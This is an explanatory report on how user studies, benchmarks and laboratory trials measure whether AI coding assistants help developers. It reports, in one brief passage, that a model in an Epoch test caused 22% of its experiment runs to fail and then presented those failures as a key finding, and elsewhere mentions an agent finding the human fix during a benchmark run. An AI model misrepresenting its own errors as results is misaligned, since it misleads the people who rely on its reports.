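# Is code generated by language models useful to working developers? What user studies measure and what they have found

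## What usefulness to a developer means and how a study can measure it

A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to help write software. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code to continue or answer what a person types. The first widely adopted assistant, GitHub Copilot, came out in June 2022. GitHub, the website where developers store and jointly edit much of the world's software, counted 110 million proposed changes in September 2026 that an AI agent had first drafted. These made up more than 40% of the month's proposed changes, up from 17% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

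Counts like these show that developers use the tools, but not whether the drafts help, because a developer can throw a draft away or spend longer repairing it than writing the code would have taken. Researchers have studied whether the drafts help with laboratory experiments, recordings of people at work, trials that allow or forbid the assistant at random, activity records, surveys and case studies. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because they counted different things as useful and compared the assisted work with different alternatives.

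### From bug report to release

Suppose a customer of a booking service reports that reservations made late in the evening appear under the next day's date. The report becomes an issue, an entry in the project's list of problems and tasks. A developer reproduces the fault, reads the code, and finds that the program converts times to the wrong time zone. The developer fixes this in six lines and adds a test, a small program that checks that a late booking gets the right date. The developer saves the work as a commit, a labelled change that anyone can later undo, and opens a pull request, which asks the rest of the team to review the commits. A colleague reads it, asks for one more test, and then accepts the change, which is merged into the project's main copy. A week later the team publishes a release, a numbered version with a list of what is new, and the customer sees the correct dates.

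*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) treats software development as a production chain in which lines of code combine into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to releases. A researcher can measure output at any of these stages, and the choice matters because a tool may speed up one stage without speeding up the next. On GitHub, Demirer and colleagues found that coding assistants raised the number of commits far more than the number of releases. They attribute the difference to the human work of reviewing and launching software between the two.

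Three generations of assistants have entered this chain at different points. Autocomplete, the original form of Copilot, suggests the next few lines while the developer types. The developer decides what to write and where, and accepts or ignores each suggestion within seconds. Chat windows such as ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. Developers used them to explain code or find bugs, and usually copied the answers into their code by hand until Copilot and Cursor built chat into the code editor in September 2023.

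Synchronous agents spread from early 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task. The model replies with text that may include a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. To fix the time-zone bug, an agent could search the code for date handling, edit the six lines, run the tests, read the error message and try again, while the developer watches and is free to interrupt. Claude Code, run on the developer's own machine, is an agent of this type.

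An asynchronous agent runs the same loop without the developer following along. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, and it works on a remote computer and opens a draft pull request. The distinction between synchronous and asynchronous agents has since become less clear, because tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 16% and 23% of the 129,134 GitHub projects in their sample had adopted coding agents of some kind by the end of October 2025.

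With each generation of these tools, developers write less code and inspect more. A 2022 finding about autocomplete may therefore apply poorly to a 2026 agent, even if both are called Copilot.

### What "useful" can mean

A manager who asks whether the assistant was useful for the time-zone bug could mean several things. Most commonly, the manager wants to know whether the developer finished sooner. Over a month, the question becomes whether the team closed more issues or published more releases. A developer who saves time doesn't always close more issues, because the saved hour may go to a feature that nobody asked for. The manager may also be asking about the quality of the code: whether it is correct, so that the customer's booking shows the right date, and whether it is maintainable, meaning that somebody else can change it in a year without breaking it. The assistant could also reduce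 effort, so that a developer takes just as long but ends the day less tired. Finally, it can affect how well the developer understands the program. Someone who tracks down the fault by hand learns how the program handles time and will probably find the next such fault faster, while someone who accepts a ready-made fix may learn nothing.

A tool can be useful in one of these senses and not in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding mentally. Half of the respondents reported both. In addition, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and timing tasks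 would not measure that kind of usefulness. The respondents were volunteers who already used agents, so the figures describe users of agents, not developers in general. Developers can also be satisfied with a tool that saves them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of developers at the bank BNY were satisfied with Copilot, while around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week.

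Research on developers' productivity had run into this problem long before language models, and the best-known response to it is a framework from 2021 called SPACE. The name stands for five dimensions:

- Satisfaction and well-being: how developers feel about their work, their tools and their team.
- Performance: the outcome, for example whether the code reliably does its job and whether customers use it.
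- Activity: counts of things done, such as commits, pull requests and reviews.
- Communication and collaboration: how well people share knowledge and fit their work together.
- Efficiency and flow: progress with few interruptions, delays and handovers.

SPACE is a checklist for choosing measures and does not produce a score. Its advice, as summarised in *EngThrive* (2026), is to cover at least three dimensions, to include at least one measure of how people perceive their work, and to expect the measures to conflict. A single measure can mislead because the same change can have different causes. For example, a rise in commits, a measure of activity, may mean that the tools got better or that people are working evenings to get round bad ones.

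By one count, most studies of assistants have followed this advice. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review that sorted 39 studies by SPACE dimension, found that 35 of them covered more than one. A finer-grained review is less reassuring. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) covered 45 papers and reports and found 187 different "markers", or concrete ways of measuring productivity or something close to it, of which a typical study used five.

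Many of the 187 measures cover the same thing in different ways. Completion time was the most common subject, but some researchers recorded it in minutes, some asked developers to estimate a percentage, and others asked them to rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Wittig and colleagues concluded that even closely related results can usually be compared only by direction (better or worse), not by size. They also separated the 27 papers that set out to study productivity from 18 that studied related subjects, such as satisfaction. They found measures of stress, fatigue and other aspects of well-being only when they looked beyond explicit measures of productivity.

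Results also vary with the method of measurement. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. One contributing cause is the wording of questionnaires. A developer who disagrees with the statement "the tool improves my productivity" may have noticed no change or may have slowed down, and the answer doesn't show which. The gap is only suggestive, because many of the 167 results came from the same papers and the perceived and objective results often concern different things. It is still a reason to check how a study measured something before considering its results.

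### When a suggestion pays

Time is the meaning that studies measure most, and a simple sum shows when an assistant saves it. The developer has to ask for the code and wait for it, then check it, and then repair it if it is wrong. Write p for the chance that the code is right. On average the assistant saves time when

**time to ask and wait + time to check + (1 − p) × time to repair < time to write by hand.**

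Suppose asking and waiting take 3 minutes, checking takes 8, the code is wrong four times in ten, and a repair takes 25 minutes. Using the tool then takes 3 + 8 + 0.4 × 25 = 21 minutes on average. With the same tool, task and quality of suggestion, a developer who needs 30 minutes to write the code by hand saves 9 minutes, while one who knows this part of the program well and needs only 18 loses 3.

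Studies report such results on two scales that are easy to confuse. The change in time is the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one. For the slower developer that is 21/30 − 1 = −0.30, so the task took 30% less time. For the expert it is 21/18 − 1 = 0.17, so the task took 17% longer. The speed-up factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it, which is 30/21 = 1.43 for the slower developer and 18/21 = 0.86 for the expert. A factor below one means a slowdown. A factor of 2 ("twice as fast") means 50% less time, and a factor of 1.5 means 33% less.

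The sum also gives each developer a break-even point. The expert gains only if the code is right more than 72% of the time, while the slower developer gains if it is right more than 24% of the time. Even if the assistant never erred, asking and checking would still take 11 minutes, so the slower developer could work at most about 2.7 times as fast, and the expert about 1.6 times. Better models raise p, but they don't reduce the reading time unless the code also becomes easier to check or trustworthy enough to skip checking.

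OpenAI did the same calculation in *GDPval* (2025), a test of language models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, took about four and a half minutes, and graders preferred its result to the human one 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% of tasks from scratch, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a speed-up factor of 1.12. Dividing the expert's time by the model's alone gives a factor of 90. Under the same rule, the weaker GPT-4o made the expert slower. The rule is harsh because it assumes a full redo whenever the model's draft loses to the expert's own work, though such a draft may need only a small correction.

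Developers seem to do a rough version of the calculation themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% said they skip the agent when doing the task by hand would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task. One respondent complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". Developers don't know p for a given task, so they have to guess it before asking, and a bad guess wastes all the time spent asking and checking.

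A developer can do other work while an asynchronous agent runs, though switching between tasks has its own drawbacks. Elapsed time and the developer's working time then differ, and a study has to choose which one to measure.

A more serious complication is that the sum assumes the developer finds every mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models checking as a search that can fail. If a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, V minutes of checking will catch it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes in the example above, eight minutes of checking catch about 80% of the faulty suggestions. Measured time falls from 21 minutes to 19 because the developer doesn't repair the faults they miss, and faulty code goes out on 8% of tasks. If each missed fault takes two hours to fix later, the true average is about 29 minutes, barely less than the 30 the developer needs by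 hand. Skipping the check altogether cuts measured time to 3 minutes but raises the average to 51 once later repairs are included.

A time saving means little unless we also know how the error rate changed. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) contains a related model, in which delegating work to an AI without checking it can lower the overall chance of success whenever the AI is less reliable than the worker. Lijo proposes that studies report both the time saved and the extra faults that get through, then calculate how much time a fault can take up before the tool stops saving time overall. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each of those faults takes up less than 600 minutes.

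Misplaced trust is especially harmful in this model. With κ at 5 minutes, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes a task by checking less, but loses about 33 once the extra faults are counted. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers that checked financial summaries written by another model. The true error rate was 30%. Reviewers given that figure let no wrong numbers through, while reviewers told "3%" let one through in 22.5% of summaries. The test did not show whether human programmers behave the same way.

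### Why a study needs a comparison

The time by hand, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is hard to measure because once a developer has fixed the bug with an assistant, nobody can observe how long the same developer would have taken without one, starting fresh. Every study has to find a substitute for that time.

Simple comparisons are a poor way to estimate an assistant's effect. Developers choose which tasks to use it on, and if they choose the easy ones, the assistant looks fast because the tasks were easy. Developers who adopt a tool may already have been busier or keener than those who don't. A before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a new project or a looming deadline. These are selection effects or similar problems, in which the cases with the assistant differ from those without it in some other way that affects the outcome.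 Researchers can adjust for the differences they have recorded, but they usually record few. Wittig and colleagues found that only 15 of the 27 papers explicitly about productivity discussed any such outside influence on their results. Developer experience, the most common, appeared in six.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning the assistant to developers or tasks. Before the work begins, the groups then differ only by chance in task difficulty, developer enthusiasm and any other factor, including those the researchers didn't think of. If their results differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assistant is the likely cause. Most trials measure the effect of being allowed to use an assistant, since developers who have permission may still write some of the code by hand.

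Researchers can randomise people or tasks. If they randomise people, they give a random half of the developers access to the tool, which suits a company that is introducing it anyway. The study can run for months, long enough for people to learn the tool and for effects on their colleagues to show. But developers differ widely in speed and in the work they do, so the study needs many of them to detect an effect.

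If researchers randomise tasks, every developer works both with and without the assistant, so differences in personal speed largely cancel out and a few developers can yield a usable result. The research group METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), mostly with a simulated coin flip for each issue. However, what a developer learns on an assisted task may carry over to the next unassisted one, and a handful of people may not represent other developers. It is also hard to say how long each task took when an agent works on several at once. Whether researchers randomise tasks or developers, the developers know whether they have the assistant, so a trial cannot rule out that hopes or resentments affected how hard they worked.

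Where a trial takes place also affects its result. A laboratory experiment gives everyone the same task under the same conditions. According to *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, laboratory experiments isolate how an effect arises, while field experiments capture how people behave in actual jobs. A laboratory task is usually new to everyone, which raises the time by hand in the sum above and so favours the assistant. Developers usually know their own projects already, which lowers that time and makes the assistant look less useful.

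### Reading the result

Even with perfect randomisation, the tasks done with the assistant may by chance have been a little harder. A confidence interval shows how much such chance differences could affect the result. Suppose a trial finds that tasks took 10% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% less to 8% more. The data are then compatible with a large saving, no effect or a small slowdown. Newspapers tend to report such a result as "no effect", but it would take a much narrower interval, such as 2% less to 2% more, to come close to establishing that. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

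A 95% confidence interval contains the true value 95% of the time only if researchers calculate it correctly. In studies of developers, they can easily go wrong by treating one person's tasks as independent evidence, even though a tool that suits that person will tend to help with all of them. Lijo simulated trials in which 16 developers each did 15 tasks. When the calculation treated every task as independent, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

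Small trials also miss small effects. Lijo used the spread in METR's data, which covered 16 developers working on 246 issues, to calculate that a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more. By the same calculation, reliably detecting a 10% slowdown would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers. Most companies would welcome a 10% saving, but many studies are too small to detect one.

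A trial of this kind can estimate the average effect of AI but not the share of tasks on which the assistant helped, because developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it. For METR's issues, Lijo found that this share could be anywhere between 3% and 82%.

The average can also be calculated in more than one way. Suppose an assistant turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and a 100-minute task into a 70-minute one. The first takes 50% longer and the second takes 30% less time, so the average change is a 10% increase. But the total time falls by 23%, from 110 minutes to 85. A developer deciding whether to use the assistant for the next small fix needs the results for individual tasks, while a manager who pays for the hours will care about the total, so they could correctly draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

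## Benchmark scores and what developers accept

In the calculation of whether a suggestion saves time, the quantity that depends most directly on the model is p, the chance that the generated code is right. Benchmarks count code as right if it passes some tests, but a developer who has to merge the code usually requires more than that. If a model solves 75% of the problems in a benchmark, p may therefore not be 0.75 for that developer.

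### How a benchmark grades code

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of problems with automatic marking. The model writes code for each problem, and a script runs the code against tests the model has not seen. A problem counts as solved only if the code passes every test, so an answer that fails one test gets no credit for being close.

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems like those in job interviews. In one, the model must write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The best model OpenAI tested in 2021 solved 37.7% of the problems on the first attempt. By 2024 the leading models solved about nine in ten, so the benchmark was of little use for comparing them.

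SWE-bench (2023) instead uses real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the pull requests that resolved them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, meaning a set of changes. A script then runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. For the time-zone bug, the first group would contain the test for late bookings.

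Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that people screened to remove unfair ones. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of these are still flawed. According to OpenAI, such flaws arise because people wrote the issues and tests as part of working together, often over a long discussion. A test written to check one fix can reject a different fix that works just as well.

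In August 2025 the leading models solved 70–75% of SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Research Update* (2025). Six months later, the software company Tessl reported, OpenAI judged that design problems limited the benchmark's usefulness for measuring progress among the strongest models. Newer benchmarks have harder or longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in mid-2026, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. In MirrorCode, the AI has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code (O'Connell, *MirrorCode*, 2026).

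Which model led in late 2026 depends on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of long jobs done by typing commands, MindStudio listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. But Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 points to 164 in Epoch's index of software engineering benchmarks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the later GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 specialist tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

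### What a passing test leaves out

A model's patch for the time-zone bug may pass every test and still leave the wrong date in the confirmation email, because the email uses a separate conversion that nobody mentioned in the issue. The patch may ignore the project's conventions for naming and layout, leave the documentation out of date, or add no test to catch the bug if it returns. It may change 200 lines when six would be enough, and a colleague has to read them all. The developer who submits the patch also has to understand it well enough to answer the colleague's questions and to fix it when something else goes wrong.

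METR's *Research Update* measured some of these gaps on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, attempted them without help, and its code passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work.

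Four of the 15 passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or similar rules. Two had other weaknesses, such as verbose or brittle code. METR judged that one of the four did not implement the core function correctly, even though it passed the tests.

One of the 18 issues shows the difference between correct and acceptable code. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji of a family counts as one character even though the computer stores it as several. If the text is empty, the function should return an empty text. The human version checks for this at the start. The agent's version checks for a character count of zero, but it calculates the count as the number of breaks between characters plus one, so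 the count is never below one and the check never does anything. The function returns an empty text only because of a later line written for another purpose. The result is correct, but a reviewer has to work out why, and a colleague who later reorganises the function could easily break it.

Code that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to bring one of the 15 submissions up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Since doing the work by hand would take 78 minutes, a developer would still save time if asking for the code, waiting for it and checking it took less than about 36 minutes. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, not by the people who would do the repairs. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and a small team writing an internal tool might have merged some of the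 same code.

### What maintainers would merge

In the 2025 comparison, METR's staff reviewed the code in place of the maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

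The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Whether a patch is accepted therefore depends a good deal on who reviews it and when. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (35 points without it). Roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

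In the earlier example, the code was right six times in ten and the slower developer saved 9 minutes out of 30. If a reviewer would accept the code only three times in ten (p = 0.3), the average time with the assistant rises to 3 + 8 + 0.7 × 25 = 28.5 minutes, a saving of only 1.5 minutes. The real saving is probably larger, because tidying up a patch that works should take less than the 25 minutes allowed for repairing a broken one.

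Almost all of the tests' errors were in passing patches that the maintainers would not accept. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. For these models, passing the tests was therefore close to necessary for acceptance but far from sufficient.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The proportions varied by model, which a single pass rate does not show. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

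The study's design affects the size of the gap. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects' history, which would raise the human acceptance rate and widen the gap. The most important limit is that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. A developer working with a synchronous agent can give it feedback, but the time this takes should be counted in any estimate of time saved.

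The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. Models have improved a great deal since, so the gap may be much smaller now.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has run a similar test on much newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that six models had attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work and none had met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of benchmark results, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

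Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an October round of such a test, in which six slightly older models attempted 11 tasks. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch's staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

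Little of this was programming. Only one of the five areas in October, building interactive data tools, was mainly writing software. The others were graphic design, short research reports, research on AI data centres, and research design, and some of these involve code for analysing data. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones, so the 65% probably understates how well they program. The Epoch tests are therefore weak evidence about whether developers would accept the newest models' code.

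They are better evidence about the judgement that surrounds code. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test would catch this only if somebody had anticipated the mistake.

The verdict also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always make the models look inadequate. The fact that Epoch hands over individual steps to models is arguably a better sign of their usefulness than the average score.

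### Programmers with stronger and weaker models

In the METR and Epoch tests, people judged work that a model had completed alone. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave programmers models with different benchmark scores and measured the programmers' performance. Of the 243 participants, 80% were computer science students and 11% worked in software development. Each had 35 minutes in an online code editor to complete as many tasks as possible from a set drawn from a pool of 17, and tests checked their answers.

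One group worked without a model. The others each used one of seven models, either as autocomplete or in a chat window. These included a smaller and a larger version of Code Llama, a family of open models from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers assigned participants at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which they added after that model's release. The model received the task description only if the participant typed it in. Participants could not search the web, which made working without a model slower than usual and so probably favoured the assistants.

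Without a model, participants needed 400 seconds per task on average. The groups with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, those with the larger Code Llama 64 less, and the group with GPT-4o 60 less. Those with the smaller Code Llama took 10 seconds longer than participants without a model. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and none of the groups finished significantly more tasks than the one without a model. The researchers suspect that 35 minutes was too short for participants to finish more tasks with the time they saved.

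Mozannar and colleagues concluded that better benchmark scores increase productivity, but not proportionally. In their chat results, the larger Code Llama scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the smaller one, and its users were 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only 8.3% faster (interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster). GPT-4o, the strongest model, brought no significant gain over GPT-3.5. The gains may well level off, since checking code takes time however good the model is. But with 25 to 35 people in most groups, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

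The kind of task mattered as much as the model. With an assistant, participants took 26.3% less time to rearrange data and 17.1% less to edit existing code, but 11.4% longer to solve algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. The researchers call this pattern suggestive. If it holds, the assistants helped least on the type of problem that makes up HumanEval.

Programmers' preferences were a poor guide to which model helped them. They accepted 5% of the autocomplete suggestions from the larger Code Llama, 9% from the smaller one and 15% from GPT-3.5. They also rated the larger Code Llama least helpful, at 3.3 out of 10, against 4.2 for the smaller one. Yet people using the larger model finished tasks over a minute faster on average. Its low ratings may reflect its autocomplete suggestions, which many complained ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies, which took about ten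 seconds, twice as long as the other models'. Participants also rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with both.

Companies like acceptance rates because the tools record them automatically, so the problems with this measure matter beyond the experiment. A better signal was whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code after 15, 30 or 60 seconds. By this measure, both GPT-3.5 and the larger Code Llama did better than the smaller Code Llama, which matches the task times. The comparison of preference and performance covers only a few models, though, so one slow or awkward model can change the ranking.

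### Where benchmarks earn their keep

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that no other method is as cheap, repeatable or quick. A laboratory can run the same 500 issues on a new model before releasing it, and anyone can compare the score with last year's. METR's study with maintainers needed paid experts and careful randomisation, and it came out more than five months after the release of the newest model it covered. The models in RealHumanEval are now several generations old. METR accepts much of this argument and says its results are no reason to stop comparing models by their benchmark scores.

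Benchmark scores are most reliable for judging which of two models is more useful when both were tested on the same benchmark under the same conditions and their scores are far apart but well below 100%. In RealHumanEval, the model with the lowest benchmark score was also the least useful to people. In METR's study, the scores overestimated how many patches maintainers would accept, but maintainers did accept more patches from newer models as the scores rose. Acceptance seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the scores, but the difference shrank to 4 points, an uncertain estimate, when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release.

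Small differences between strong models are much harder to interpret, as the conflicting rankings of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 suggest. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the finished human fix on GitHub in several runs, which METR had to exclude. Hong and colleagues warn that AI developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on a benchmark. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart reported that in one round of Epoch's reviews, one benchmark passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge.

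A large gap in benchmark scores can therefore help a developer choose between two assistants. It is much less useful for deciding whether to use an assistant at all, because these benchmarks don't measure how long the developer would take to write the code by hand or to check the model's code.

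## Laboratory experiments on speed

Benchmarks do not measure how long a developer would take to do a task by hand. Laboratory experiments measure this by randomly assigning programmers to do a set task with or without the assistant, then recording how long each person takes and whether the result is correct.

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023). In May and June 2022 they paid freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript, with or without Copilot. Timing started when a participant made a private copy of the starting files. A script ran twelve tests on each upload, and timing stopped at the first upload that passed them all. Participants could read the tests but not change them.

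Laboratory experiments set a fixed task and time it automatically, so researchers don't have to rely on estimates of how long the work took. But some of their other design choices can change the measured time saving, even when the assistant is the same.

### Design choices that shape the answer

Researchers must decide whether each person works in one condition or both. Peng and colleagues put each freelancer in one group, which makes small savings hard to detect. If one person needs 40 minutes for a task and another needs 120, a 10% saving is only 4 minutes for the first and 12 for the second, which is easy to miss next to the 80-minute difference between them. METR's trial avoided this by having every developer work both with and without AI.

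When programmers work both with and without the assistant, their results are subject to order effects. The first task affects how they do on the second, because they warm up, get used to the unfamiliar computer, or tire. Suppose a task takes every programmer 60 minutes by hand, the assistant saves 6 minutes, and warming up saves another 10 on the second task. If everyone works by hand first, they take 60 minutes by hand and 44 with the assistant, so the assistant appears to save 16 minutes.

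Researchers usually correct for this by having half the participants start with the assistant. Those participants take 54 minutes with it and then 50 by hand. The two halves together average 49 minutes with the assistant and 55 without, which gives the correct difference of 6 minutes. They normally rotate the tasks as well, so that a harder task isn't always done in the same condition.

Rotation cancels the effect of warming up, which helps both conditions equally, but not an effect that runs in only one direction. Suppose people learn a technique from the assistant's code that saves them 8 minutes when they later work by hand. The participants who started with the assistant now take 42 minutes on their second task, the average by hand falls to 51, and the assistant appears to save only 2 minutes. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first task each person did, but that turns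 the experiment back into one with separate groups and loses much of the precision.

Training matters too, because a new tool slows people down until they know what it does well. Peng and colleagues gave the Copilot group a one-minute video. Five of its 45 members never finished signing up and started without Copilot. Keeping such people in their randomly assigned group keeps the comparison fair, though it slightly understates the tool's effect on those who use it. A short experiment generally measures beginners, and a month of practice might change their results in either direction, since people may learn to ask better questions or to check the output less.

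Comparing only the people who finish a task can also give misleading results. Suppose ten programmers work by hand with a limit of 60 minutes, and only the five strongest finish, in 50 minutes each. With the assistant, those five would finish in 45 minutes and four of the others in 58. The assistant has helped all nine, yet the average time among those who finish rises from 50 minutes to about 51. If an assistant instead leads weaker programmers to give up, the comparison can make it look more helpful than it is.

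It is better to count people who don't finish as slower than everyone who does, and to compare the groups' median times. This works as long as more than half of each group finishes. Fewer people finish under shorter time limits, which can also hide a gain, as the 35-minute limit in RealHumanEval may have done.

Finally, participants know whether they have the assistant, and how researchers recruit and pay them can make that knowledge matter more or less. The job advertisement for Peng's experiment described Copilot as an "AI driven productivity tool" and told applicants that they would work with or without it, so those without it knew what the others had. Peng and colleagues paid for speed, which gives both groups a reason to try hard but can't guarantee that they try equally hard. Researchers who compare two models can at least give both the same interface and not tell participants which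 one they are using.

### From no measurable gain to half the time

The earliest of these experiments predates Copilot. In *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021) built an add-on for PyCharm, a program for writing Python. A programmer typed a request in English, such as "sort list x in reverse order", and the add-on listed short pieces of code, some generated by a model and some found by searching Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

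Thirty-one people with varied experience worked on 14 small Python tasks, from handling files to machine learning and drawing charts, with and without the add-on. The researchers recorded over 170 hours of work and marked the programs by hand. They had expected people to finish sooner with no loss of quality. Participants mostly liked the add-on, but they did not finish tasks significantly faster or write significantly more correct programs with it.

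The model was among the best of its time on a standard benchmark that scored how closely generated code matched a reference answer, but a high score can mean little for the programmer. For example, when asked to remove the first column of a table, the model wrote nearly the right command but left out the setting that makes it apply to columns instead of rows, a mistake somebody has to notice. Each answer was also only about a line long, and people could find it with a web search, so there wasn't much time to save.

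Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, ran a similar test of the first Copilot. Twenty-four participants did programming tasks with Copilot and with IntelliSense, the code editor's completion feature, which suggests names and commands that fit at the cursor. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), the experiment used three tasks. Copilot did not reliably shorten the time or raise the success rate, yet most participants preferred it for daily work. They said it gave them a starting point and saved them searching online. They also had trouble understanding, editing and debugging its code, which offset some of the time they had saved.

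With 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate time saving. Still, it is a second case in which people liked a tool that hadn't measurably sped them up. They may have liked it for a real benefit other than speed, such as the relief of not starting from an empty file.

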